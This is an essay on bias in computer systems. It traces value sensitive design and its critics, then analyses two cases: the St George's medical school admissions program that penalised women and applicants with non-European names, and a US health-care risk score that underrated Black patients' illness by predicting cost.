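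The experiment was small and examined plans for software, not what children learned from it, but it still reveals a weakness in the remedies. A reviewer of the specification would have found only the word "students". Hiring more women would probably not have solved the problem either. According to Huff and Cooper, even designers who knew their users would be girls relied on a stereotype, so naming the users can introduce bias as well as prevent it. Field tests with both boys and girls would have been more likely to reveal the problem, because they do not depend on what the designers believe.

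### The 1995 workshop

Participants in the workshop that Friedman helped run in 1995 at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, brought their own examples. In one, blind people had been able to read a text screen line by line with a device that raised metal pins in Braille, but graphical interfaces then required them to point a mouse at things they could not see. Another was a mechanical voting machine that displayed the ballot well above the eye level of short voters, many of them elderly women.

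Several of the workshop's eight recommendations resemble those in the journal paper, but others concern how companies organise their work. Friedman and colleagues suggested that developers record biases as they already record bugs, and correct in a later release any they missed in the first. They also wanted to build checks for bias into the procedures that software companies were adopting under ISO 9000, an international standard that required them to document how they gathered requirements and tested their products.

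A record of biases may grow more slowly than a list of bugs, because users notice when a program crashes, but a rejected loan applicant who sees only her own letter may not be able to tell that the system is biased. Another recommendation partly addresses this difficulty by calling for early public discussion of a design with everyone who has a stake in it. The stakeholders in a payroll system include the employees whose records it holds as well as the managers and office staff who use it.

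Eric Brok, one of the participants, proposed extending the three kinds by separating bias in what a system assumes about its users, such as a ballot that hangs too high, from bias in its content, such as a list of candidates that outside forces have skewed. The other participants found the distinction blurry. But in 1998 the philosopher Philip Brey drew a similar one, between bias against a system's users and bias against the people its information represents. He recalls this in Brey (2009), *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*.

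### One root among several

Friedman was already working on a broader project, which took its name from "Value-Sensitive Design", an article she published in the magazine *interactions* in late 1996. Value sensitive design is an approach to designing technology that considers human values throughout the process, and bias is only one of its concerns.

In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the method to a 1992 paper on human agency by Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn. Friedman and Kahn analysed what it means for a person or a machine to act, and what this implies about moral responsibility. They then considered the consequences for designing computer systems, and ended by calling for research into people's moral psychology. The later method also combines analysis of concepts, attention to technical features and study of people.

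Friedman and Hendry do not mention the bias paper in this account of the method's origins, but other evidence suggests it played a larger part. The 1996 article in *interactions* cited it, along with Huff and Cooper's experiment and several sources on the airline systems and the medical match. The following year, Friedman reprinted the bias paper in *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, beside the one on agency. Brey even dates the study of embedded values in computing from the bias paper. That is a little generous, since Moor had written about invisible programming values in 1985, but Friedman and Nissenbaum went much further in collecting and sorting cases.

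In *User Autonomy* (1996), Friedman and Nissenbaum also announced a workshop on how software can help or hinder people in acting on their own decisions. The 1997 book covered accountability for computer errors and access to communications for everyone, as well as bias. The Public Sphere Project's later summary, *Value Sensitive Design*, lists the study of bias as one of several uses of the approach.

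In May 1999, Friedman, Nissenbaum and three other researchers used National Science Foundation funding to meet in Washington and set a research agenda. "Value sensitive design" was then a loose label for projects whose members mostly worked separately. That year, Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington and founded a laboratory with him. The label gradually came to mean their method.

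The bias paper was therefore an important source for value sensitive design, but one of several. It provided a carefully defined value and real cases in which designers had harmed that value, sometimes without meaning to. It contributed less to the method, because Friedman and Nissenbaum analysed a concept and examined existing systems but did not interview travel agents or survey medical students. The study of the people concerned, which became a central part of value sensitive design, owes more to the 1992 paper.

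### Three investigations and two groups of people

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) describes the method in detail. It defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", but emphasises values with moral weight and lists 13 as examples. One of these is freedom from bias, and its definition mentions the three kinds of bias identified in 1996.

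The method combines three sorts of investigation:

- A *conceptual* investigation asks whom a technology will affect and which values are at stake, and works out what those values mean.
- An *empirical* investigation studies the people themselves, through interviews, surveys, experiments or any other method of social science.
- A *technical* investigation examines how the features of a technology support or hinder a value, or develops new features to support it.

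Researchers using value sensitive design go back and forth between conceptual, technical and empirical work. In a project on web browsers, for example, the team first defined informed consent and then redesigned a browser so that people could see which sites were storing information about them. Tests showed that constant requests for permission could lead users to agree without thinking, so the team added to its definition that obtaining consent should distract people as little as possible.

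The method also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the system without interacting with it. For instance, designers of medical records systems have often considered doctors and insurers but neglected patients. The 1996 cases also include indirect stakeholders. Travel agents used Sabre, but rival airlines lost bookings because of it. Rural patients depended on the medical match but had no part in it.

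### A window for an office without one

A study by Kahn, Friedman and colleagues shows how the parts fit together. The researchers considered whether a large screen with a live picture of the scene outside could give the many people who work in windowless offices some of the benefits of a real view.

They began with a conceptual investigation. Earlier research had linked views of nature to lower stress and faster recovery from surgery, so the values at stake for office workers included health and creativity. But the camera pointed at a public plaza with a fountain, and people walking past would appear on a stranger's wall without knowing it. This made them indirect stakeholders with an interest in privacy.

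The empirical investigation therefore had two parts. In the laboratory, some participants worked beside a real window, some beside a screen that showed the same view, and others beside a blank covering. The researchers measured their heart rates, tracked where they looked, set them tasks and interviewed them. In their preliminary results, Friedman and colleagues report that people looked at the screen as often as at the window, but that when they looked for at least 30 seconds, the real window relieved mild stress more.

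In the plaza, the team surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed another 30 people in depth. More women than men were concerned about the invasion of privacy, whether the picture went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see it. The team also asked the office workers some of the same questions. Men in the plaza worried more than men who had worked beside the screen, but the women in the two groups gave similar answers.

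A study of office workers alone would have found a modest benefit and no drawback. Including the passers-by shows that the screen benefits office workers but raises privacy concerns among the people walking past, especially women. This does not prove a bias in the 1996 sense, because a concern about privacy is not yet an unfair harm, but it can help designers decide where to look for bias. A technical investigation could then compare features. For example, some office video systems blur the picture to protect privacy, but researchers would have to test whether people still find a blurred fountain relaxing.

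Freedom from bias itself guided another project, UrbanSim, which predicts how a city will grow over 20 years or more under different policies. Borning and his colleagues decided that the program should not favour one means of transport over another. This made their work harder, because a model can represent car journeys with fairly large map areas but needs much smaller ones for walking. A version that used only large areas would have left out pedestrians for purely technical reasons, which could well have counted as technical bias if planners had relied on it.

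### Whose values, and on what grounds

The publisher introduced Friedman's 1997 book with the question "Whose values?", and critics of value sensitive design have kept asking it. In 2009, Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues objected that a ready-made list of values encourages researchers to look for those values and miss what else people care about. Friedman and colleagues had presented their list only as an aid to thinking and warned that it was incomplete. Borning and Michael Muller reviewed the method in 2012 and also thought such lists were useful when a team has little time for interviews. But they wanted readers to know that Western, upper-middle-class academics had written the lists, and recommended that researchers consider sharing decisions with stakeholders.

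The choice of stakeholders can matter as much as the choice of values. In some projects, almost everyone is an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. This is sensible when time is short, but a small group that is moderately harmed would be considered last. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias covers such groups too, since it sets no minimum number of victims.

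Another dispute concerns whether any values are universal. Friedman, Kahn and Borning maintain that some are, and present this as a finding of psychology and anthropology, but they add that cultures express these values differently. An igloo has no separate rooms, for example, but the Inuit have conventions that give people some privacy inside it. Critics reply that privacy and autonomy may belong to individualist cultures, while other cultures place more weight on group cohesion. Borning later criticized the position he had helped to formulate. He and Muller warned that people who believe in universal values sometimes come to see their own culture as the keeper of those values and impose them on others.

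The disagreement depends partly on how abstractly one describes a value. Friedman, Kahn and Borning observe that values look more universal when described abstractly and more local when described concretely. That is a fair reply, but "some privacy" is too abstract to help a designer decide whether to blur a picture. Borning and Muller would let each team take its own position on universal values. The method would lose little, because a team must in any case find out what the people affected by its system think.

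In 2007, the philosopher Anders Albrechtslund raised the more serious objection that designers could use the method to serve Nazi values, because it is not based on an ethical theory. Noëmi Manders-Huits added in 2011 that the method includes no way to tell a moral value from a mere wish, and no principle for deciding which values matter most. She argued that designers should choose an ethical theory and state it openly.

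Albrechtslund's charge seems overstated when applied to the 2006 version of the method, which emphasises fairness, justice and human welfare. Manders-Huits's is harder to answer, because these values can conflict. When they do, Friedman and colleagues recommend discussion among the stakeholders, which may favour the most powerful. Some teams have done what Manders-Huits recommends. One used the ethics of care to think about robots in healthcare, and another used the theory of just war to design a hypothetical system for controlling weapons.

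The bias paper's definition of unfairness also lacks a stated theory. Stating one would let people outside a design team see the team's reasons clearly and challenge them. It would not end the arguments, because two teams with different theories could still build different systems.

None of this helps much if an employer is unwilling to consider values. Friedman, Kahn and Borning admit that values may conflict with profit and power. They hope that a worked-out alternative will at least help citizens and employees dispute the claim that a harmful design was the only reasonable choice.

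### Can a thing have values?

Some people would reject the whole approach because they think technology is neutral. A hammer can drive a nail, flatten dough or kill someone, so only the user's choice seems to deserve praise or blame. Brey calls this the neutrality thesis and replies to it in stages.

Brey agrees that no single consequence follows from every use of a hammer, but he denies that an artifact needs such a consequence to have embedded values. A petrol car can serve as a museum piece or a shelter from the rain, but companies keep making cars because people drive them, so driving is a *central* use and sheltering is a *peripheral* one. Nearly all driving burns fuel, pollutes the air and makes noise. Brey calls such effects built-in consequences, meaning strong tendencies that an owner might still avoid with special equipment. When a built-in consequence promotes or harms something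 that people value, it is an embedded value or disvalue. For example, software that contains spyware harms privacy in all its typical uses, so harm to privacy is an embedded disvalue of that software.

The setting can add consequences. Brey adapts an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, in which a bridge is 180 centimetres high. Such a bridge will stop taller vehicles anywhere. In the example, it crosses the main road from a city to an island, the city's buses are too tall to pass under it, and most black residents travel by bus while most white residents own cars. The bridge therefore lets one racial group reach the island easily and keeps the other away.

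This is a convincing answer to the neutrality thesis, but it covers some kinds of bias better than others. The central use of Sabre's screen was to help agents compare flights, and the ranking favoured American in that use. But the cash machine in the 1996 paper became unfair only in a neighbourhood where most people could not read. Emergent bias often appears in unusual settings like this, so a list of built-in consequences could easily omit it.

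Brey says that people can identify embedded values largely without observing a system in use, but his example of a bridge shows that they still need to know a good deal about the system's surroundings. Friedman and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that a design makes some values easier to realise and others harder, but that the result also depends on what users want to do. Their view is closer than Brey's to the 1996 account of bias as a property of a system in use.

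### Describing the data

*Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* attributes growing interest in the method partly to wider awareness that algorithms can consistently disadvantage whole classes of people. Many of these algorithms are learned from data, and their builders often get that data from someone else and may know little about its origin.

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Friedman and the linguist Emily Bender proposed a remedy for bias, asking anyone who publishes a collection of language to describe it in a standard form. A data statement explains why the compilers chose the texts or recordings and which variety of a language these contain. It also describes the speakers or writers, the circumstances of their speech or writing, and the annotators, who labelled the material. Bender and Friedman took their definition of bias and its three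 kinds from the 1996 paper.

Suppose a company wants to build an automatic telephone service from recorded conversations. If the speakers often expressed contempt for some group, the service may reproduce that preexisting bias. If the transcribers had to use standard spellings for dialect words, the service may have a technical bias against people who use those words. And if the speakers were all young people from one city, emergent bias may appear when elderly people from elsewhere start to call.

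A data statement helps most with the last problem, because the company can compare the speakers with its expected callers before the service opens. Friedman and Nissenbaum had similarly advised designers to state whom a system suits. A data statement helps less with the first problem, since a description of the speakers does not reveal everything they said. It can help with any of these problems only if somebody reads it and acts on it.

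Getting people to write data statements was also difficult. In their 2023 paper *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman revised the form and looked for ways to make its use normal practice among people who work with language data. The Value Sensitive Design Lab also offers a guide that explains each element and how best to complete it.

Data statements are now one of 22 methods in Friedman and Hendry (2026), *Value Sensitive Design, second edition*, published in March 2026. According to the lab, about 40 per cent of the book is new, including a treatment of bias in computing as its own area of application. The publisher's description presents responsible AI as one challenge among many, alongside social media and sustainable agriculture, energy, healthcare and transport. This suggests that Friedman and Hendry regard AI as another use for a general method, not as a reason to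 replace it.

Other researchers think value sensitive design needs to be more clearly defined before AI developers can follow it. *Designing Value-Sensitive AI* (2026), a notice from the German research institute CAIS, reports that Christina Cociancig and Hendrik Heuer have proposed a more systematic and transparent way to apply the method to AI systems.

Friedman is more concerned that engineers will be too intimidated to begin. The Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026) describes a podcast interview in which she said that many engineers feel paralysed by moral questions, and that she and Hendry wanted to give them tools for building better systems, if not perfect ones. Hendry advised design teams to agree on working definitions. For bias, teams could start with the 1996 definition.

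## A medical school's program built to copy its selectors

Friedman and Nissenbaum advise designers to look for preexisting bias in the client's specification. At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, the specification was, in effect, to copy the human selectors. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, wrote a program in the 1970s to screen applications as he and his colleagues did, and by 1982 it had replaced them in the initial selection. In February 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality (CRE), which enforced Britain's law against racial discrimination, reported that the school had discriminated against women and members of ethnic minorities.

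St George's rejected most applicants on their written application alone, so the initial selection mattered a great deal. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that the school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed only a quarter of them, but made offers to about 70 per cent of those it interviewed. Franglen, one of the selectors, found reading the applications slow work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he also hoped that a program would treat applicants more fairly by removing inconsistencies between selectors.

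### How the program scored an applicant

The program used details from the form that applicants sent to the Universities' Central Council on Admissions (UCCA), the national admissions service. The form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The program treated each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", combined this with sex and academic details, and produced a score that determined who got an interview.

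The CRE found that applicants received a 15-point penalty for a non-European name and an average penalty of 3 points for being a woman. These points were probably added to the score, because a low score was better, although IEEE Spectrum describes them as deductions. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes a test that supports this reading. In November 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, watched an administrator enter an application and asked him to change two of the entries. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which was good enough for an interview, and 37 as a woman who was not white, which would have led to rejection. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties combined.

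As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race. If they had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 42 would have received an offer. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) also gives the figure of 60, but for a single year and only for non-Caucasian applicants.

### Written by hand, fitted to past decisions

Franglen first analysed how the selectors made their choices. He then wrote a program to imitate them and modified it until its results had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. In 1979 the program and the selectors both assessed that year's applicants, and administrators concluded from the close match that the program could replace the selectors at this stage.

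Franglen chose what the program would consider, wrote its rules and revised them after seeing the results, using past admissions decisions as the standard for when to stop. Lowry and Macpherson mention no procedure that calculated the weights automatically. Franglen did tell colleagues that the rules came from data on earlier admissions, so he may have used statistics to set some of the weights. Some later descriptions make the process sound more automated, like machine learning. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, states that the school "trained an algorithm", and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 43* lists previous admissions decisions among the system's data.

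Because Franglen aimed for a close match with selectors who already marked down applicants with foreign names, the program acquired their bias without anybody at St George's having to declare that such applicants should do worse. Parliament, by contrast, had openly declared that unmarried fathers did not count. Still, the penalty can't have entered the program unnoticed. The screen had an entry for ethnicity, which the UCCA form did not supply, so somebody must have decided to infer it and give it a weight. With a learned system, even that decision may be unnecessary, because training can give weight to a surname or birthplace if it helps to predict what the selectors did.

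### What a close match could hide

Lowry and Macpherson conclude from the correlation of 90 to 95 per cent that the program only reproduced bias already in the selection process. They are probably right about the direction of the bias, but the correlation can't establish that the program's bias was the same size as the selectors'.

IEEE Spectrum interprets the figure to mean that the program and the selectors agreed on 90 to 95 per cent of applicants. If so, they disagreed about 100 to 200 of every 2,000, more than the number who may have lost interviews through bias. The program could therefore have been noticeably harsher or milder than the selectors towards minorities and still have matched them this well overall. The same is true if the figure is a correlation in the strict sense, which measures how closely two sets of gradings rise and fall together. Franglen would have had to compare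 the results for women and minorities separately to detect such a difference.

The program could also have changed who suffered from the bias without changing its average size. If half the selectors added 30 points to the score of anyone with a non-European name and the other half added none, a program that copied their average would add 15 points every time. A fairly strong applicant who could pass with 15 extra points but not with 30 would now pass. A borderline applicant who could not pass with 15 would previously have had an even chance of meeting an unprejudiced selector, and would now have none. The consistency Franglen wanted would have made the treatment of such applicants more systematic, which is one of the two conditions in the 1996 definition of bias.

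The comparison was also the wrong test for unfairness. It checked whether the program chose the same people as the selectors, not whether those people would make the best doctors, so removing the penalties could have made the program look less accurate.

### Ignored warnings and an open door

Several people had a chance to stop the program. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed it before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum reports that staff worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants later conducted an internal review and noticed that the program took account of names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the effect would be marginal. All the losses fell on women and minorities, though the effect may have seemed marginal to someone thinking about all the applicants, since sixty people are only 3 per cent of 2,000.

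William Evans, the administrator who later helped Collier with his test, had raised concerns in 1984. According to an internal memo that Collier quotes, Evans's manager told him to keep the matter confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Collier was known for his work on discrimination. He had noticed handwritten numbers on interviewees' forms and wrote the dean four letters about selection, but the only reply did not address his concerns. He learned what the numbers meant only because he happened to walk past the open door of the office where Evans was using the program.

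Franglen came in during the test. When Collier told him the program was illegal, he answered, "It used to be worse." He may have meant an earlier version of the program or the selectors before it, but either way he knew about the bias.

The next day, Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, wrote to the CRE. The CRE published its report on 25 February 1988, and four days later the government told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, 1988). The CRE chose not to issue a formal notice against the school, which had cooperated with the inquiry. St George's scrapped the program, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three of them. If 60 people a year had lost interviews during the four years of full use, the total would have been 240.

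The school said it had not known about the racial element, and that nobody had mentioned it when the program came up for review. Evans's warning makes this hard to accept as a defence of the institution, although many of the staff did not know. The CRE criticised the staff who had never found out what the program contained and those who knew but did not report it. It recommended that everyone involved in selection should learn what the programs they use contain, and that nobody should have sole charge of any stage.

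Colleagues shunned Collier and told him he had lost any chance of becoming a professor. He became one several years later and eventually received a public apology. Burke never did, according to Gulliver (2019), in *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*.

### A higher share of minority students than most

St George's had a better record on race than most London medical schools, at least by the number of minority students it admitted. Burke and Collier had themselves supplied the figures in a 1986 study. They looked at the names of students taking their final examinations at 11 London schools from 1982 to 1984, checked photographs where they could, and counted doubtful cases as European. About 12 per cent of the students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 14 per cent at the Royal Free and 5 per cent at Westminster.

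This doesn't refute the charge against St George's. A school's share of minority students means little without their share of its applicants. Suppose 30 per cent of equally qualified applicants to one school have non-European names but only 12 per cent of its students do, while at another school both figures are 5 per cent. The first school has a larger share of minority students but treats minority applicants worse. In the 1980s nobody could make this comparison, because UCCA did not record applicants' ethnic origin.

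A medical course took about five years, so students who sat their finals in 1984 had mostly started by 1979, before the program took over selection. The figures therefore reflect human selection and are not evidence that the program treated later applicants fairly.

In addition, many minority students had entered St George's through clearing, the process by which universities fill their remaining places after the school examination results come out. According to Younge, the CRE found that 37 per cent of non-Caucasian students had entered this way, compared with 11 per cent of Caucasians. These students had presumably failed to get an offer from St George's earlier in the year, and then got in because their grades were good. If both percentages applied to an intake that was 12 per cent non-Caucasian, about 9 per cent of the students admitted by the ordinary route would have been non-Caucasian.

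Lowry and Macpherson found the comparison with other schools "more worrying than reassuring". Schools with fewer minority students than St George's may have attracted fewer minority applicants, or they may have discriminated more. If people made the initial selection at those schools, an investigator had no program to examine to find out which was true.

### Whose bias it was

In the 1996 classification, the bias at St George's is preexisting because the selectors' judgements were biased before Franglen copied them. It was societal to the extent that the whole panel shared it. It may also have been individual, since Franglen was both a selector and the program's designer, but the published scores do not show how much of the penalty reflected his own views.

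The computer did not create the problem of guessing race from a surname and a birthplace, because the selectors had also judged people from their written applications. The guessing looks like a technical bias because it reduces a complicated human category to two categories, and it would have misclassified some people. For example, a black applicant born in London with the surname Campbell might have counted as Caucasian. Better guesses would still have left the penalty in place and only made the program apply it more accurately.

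Emergent bias could have developed if the program had stayed in use. Once the selectors stopped doing the initial screening, they produced no new decisions for Franglen to compare with the program's. Unless somebody revised it, the program would have kept applying the selectors' attitudes from the late 1970s after they had changed their minds or retired.

### A penalty that an outsider could prove

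Before November 1986, Collier and Burke could show that London medical schools had few minority students, but not why. A selector accused of prejudice could reply that another candidate had seemed more promising, and might sincerely believe it. But investigators could see that the program added 15 points for a non-European name, whatever the applicant's academic record.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. People hide their reasons and often don't know them, so nobody can reliably find out how a selector would have judged the same applicant under another name. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one entry and run it again. Collier had done almost exactly this, but he changed sex and race together and so could not separate their effects without the CRE's figures.

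Kleinberg and colleagues add that this advantage depends on rules that make organisations keep their algorithms and data and open them to inspection. Without such rules, they think discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. The St George's case supports both parts of their argument. The penalty was visible in the program for four years, but rejected applicants had no access to the program, and those who did mostly kept quiet.

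Changing one entry would also have revealed less if the program had not used ethnicity explicitly. Suppose Franglen had omitted it but penalised applicants from certain schools because this helped to match the selectors' choices. Changing the surname would then have had no effect on the score, even if most pupils at those schools belonged to minorities. To find the bias, an investigator would have had to compare results across many applicants or examine the past decisions that Franglen had tried to match.

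The program's penalty is also evidence about the selectors, since Franglen had tuned it to agree with them, though it can't show which of them were prejudiced or exactly how strongly. The penalty is hard to explain innocently. Lowry and Macpherson point out, for instance, that everyone who applied on a UCCA form would have had a good command of English, so poor English was not a plausible reason for it.

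Scrapping the program did not by itself remove the prejudice it had copied. If the school had returned the work to the same selectors, applicants would have faced much the same bias, with no score that could reveal it. The CRE therefore also recommended training for selectors and a question about racial origin on the UCCA form, so that schools could compare the people they accepted with those who applied.

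UCCA began to monitor applicants' ethnic origin in 1990. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) followed 6,901 people who applied in 1990 to the 28 medical schools in the United Kingdom. Minority applicants fared worse at 12 of the schools, and having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin. This suggests that some selectors were still reacting to names. Detecting this pattern took a national study, whereas Collier had found it at St George's by changing two entries on a screen.

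## A health-care risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

The program at St George's had an entry for ethnicity, which Collier could change to see how the score changed. A commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care had no such entry, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. This was because the score predicted how much a patient would cost, and health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

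Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019). The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments with their primary care doctors. These programs are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year in the United States.

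### The same score, compared with two outcomes

The researchers studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

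The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developers deliberately left out race. They trained the score to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the target and the patients' medical records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get. They tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. If R is the score and Y is some outcome, the test requires that

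E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black],

meaning that white and Black patients with the same score have the same average outcome. The result depends on what Y is.

The score came close to passing when Y was cost but failed when Y was illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses could not fully explain the gap.

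The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as poor transport, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. They did not measure how much each one contributed.

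Simpler comparisons would not have revealed the problem. Black patients had a slightly higher average score than white patients, and they made up about 12 per cent of the sample but 18 per cent of those the score automatically selected. Their care also cost more on average, because they averaged 1.9 chronic conditions, against 1.2 for white patients. These figures, like the share of minority students at a medical school, mean little unless we know how many people in each group should have been selected.

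### Two equally ill patients

Suppose Joan, who is white, and Denise, who is Black, both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. Joan sees her specialists regularly. Denise lives two bus rides from the clinic and can't easily leave work, so she misses appointments. Their health and habits stay the same for two years. The care program accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000.

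| | Joan | Denise |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 3 | 3 |
| Spending per condition | $4,000 | $2,400 |
| Spending last year | $12,000 | $7,200 |
| Predicted spending this year | $12,000 | $7,200 |
| Actual spending this year | $12,000 | $7,200 |
| Accepted | Yes | No |

The prediction is exactly right for both women and does not use their race. Their scores differ because last year's spending is one of the inputs. If diagnoses had been the only inputs, Joan and Denise would have received the same score, even with cost as the target. As it is, Denise would need five chronic conditions to get the score that Joan gets with three. A more accurate prediction of cost would not help her, because the difference in cost is real.

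Because race was not an input to the score, an investigator could not check for bias by changing a patient's race and would have to compare many patients' scores with other evidence of how ill they were.

### What a different target achieved

To estimate how the bias affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the next two patients were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

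The abstract of *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* gives these figures, and a reader could easily mistake 46.5 per cent for the result of correcting the program. A corrected program would probably produce a much lower percentage. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody could know in advance, and it never moved a sicker white patient from below the line to above it.

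The retraining experiment better shows what developers could achieve. The researchers trained three new programs on two-thirds of their data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. The table shows the share of all costs and illness found among the 3 per cent of patients each program ranked highest, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
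|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The model that predicted illness also found almost as much avoidable cost, meaning the cost of hospital stays and emergency visits, as the model that predicted total cost. This weakens a reasonable defence of the original target, which is that health systems run care-management programs partly to save money. According to evidence the researchers cite, these programs do not reduce costs overall but mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital. A health system that wanted to prevent such crises would therefore have lost very little by selecting patients on illness.

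The hospital's doctors had a chance to correct the score but made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. Filling the same number of places with the patients in the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2 per cent.

The researchers then contacted the score's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, without changing the rest of the program, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

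Even a count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of need, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a similar problem in a stroke-risk model, in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis helped to predict strokes. Both are irrelevant to strokes but more common in the records of people who use a lot of health care.

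### Targets in 2025 and 2026

Some health systems now predict hospital use instead of total cost. UCLA Health's model predicts preventable hospital admissions or emergency visits, according to UC Tech News' *The Population Risk Model Redesign Project Team*. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model at UC Davis Health, which predicts hospital stays and emergency visits over the next 12 months. The UC Davis team looked for possible bias at every stage of the project, but the health system had already chosen the target because it needed to reduce unplanned stays and visits.

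Gupta and colleagues checked the model on 114,311 people and found that Black and Hispanic patients went to hospital more often than white patients with the same predicted risk. They describe this both as underprediction and as slightly better calibration for Black and Hispanic patients. Both descriptions can be correct because the model overestimated everyone's risk, but overestimated it less for Black and Hispanic patients. This made their predictions more accurate but put them at a disadvantage when staff compared everyone with the same cut-off. The model overestimated risk because its developers had trained it on equal numbers of people with and without a hospital or emergency visit, although such visits are uncommon.

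This check compared the model only with its own target. Hospital use is probably closer to need than total spending is, but it is still a record of the care people received. It does not include people who cannot reach a hospital, and people without a regular doctor may go to the emergency room because they have no alternative.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical software before it is used, therefore calls for a separate measure of need. This measure must not depend on the training target, clinicians must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it must come from outside the data used to build the model. The framework's software warns developers who try to use the target itself. If two measures of need lead to different verdicts, *RISED* recommends obtaining an independent measure rather than automatically abandoning the model.

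Another approach is to compare possible targets before training the full model. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, estimate how many examples a program needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. If the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differ greatly, the target has probably picked out different sorts of patients in the two groups. In health-care claims from 1,024 patients, the estimates differed significantly when the target was total cost (by a factor of about 1.4) or avoidable cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. The result for avoidable cost is a reason for caution about targets based on hospital use.

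The method worked quickly on a small sample, but Gulamali and colleagues already knew which target Obermeyer's team had found to be biased. The method also compares only the targets somebody has proposed, and a target could be unbiased between the two groups but still measure need badly in both.

Cost is sometimes the right target. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, uses predicted spending to adjust what it pays insurers for each member, because those payments are meant to cover costs. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* keeps spending as the target but corrects the predictions towards fairer levels for minority groups. Both of its methods did this without worsening the overall fit. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) notes that a model may predict spending adequately and still be unsuitable for finding people who need help. If a health system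 selected patients using a score designed for insurance payments, the mismatch would be an emergent bias.

### One bias with two sources

The manufacturer of the score in the 2019 study meant it to identify people with complex health needs, so its bias did not emerge from a change of use. The unequal spending is preexisting bias, mostly societal, and would have existed without the program. The choice of cost as the target looks like technical bias. Training requires a number for every past patient, and insurance claims provide one, whereas health has no single agreed measure.

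Neither source would have produced this result alone. Joan and Denise would have had the same predicted cost if health systems had spent the same on equally ill patients, and the unequal spending would have mattered much less if the score had predicted illness. Friedman and Nissenbaum's examples include systems with several biases, each from its own source, but here a single bias arose from two sources combined.

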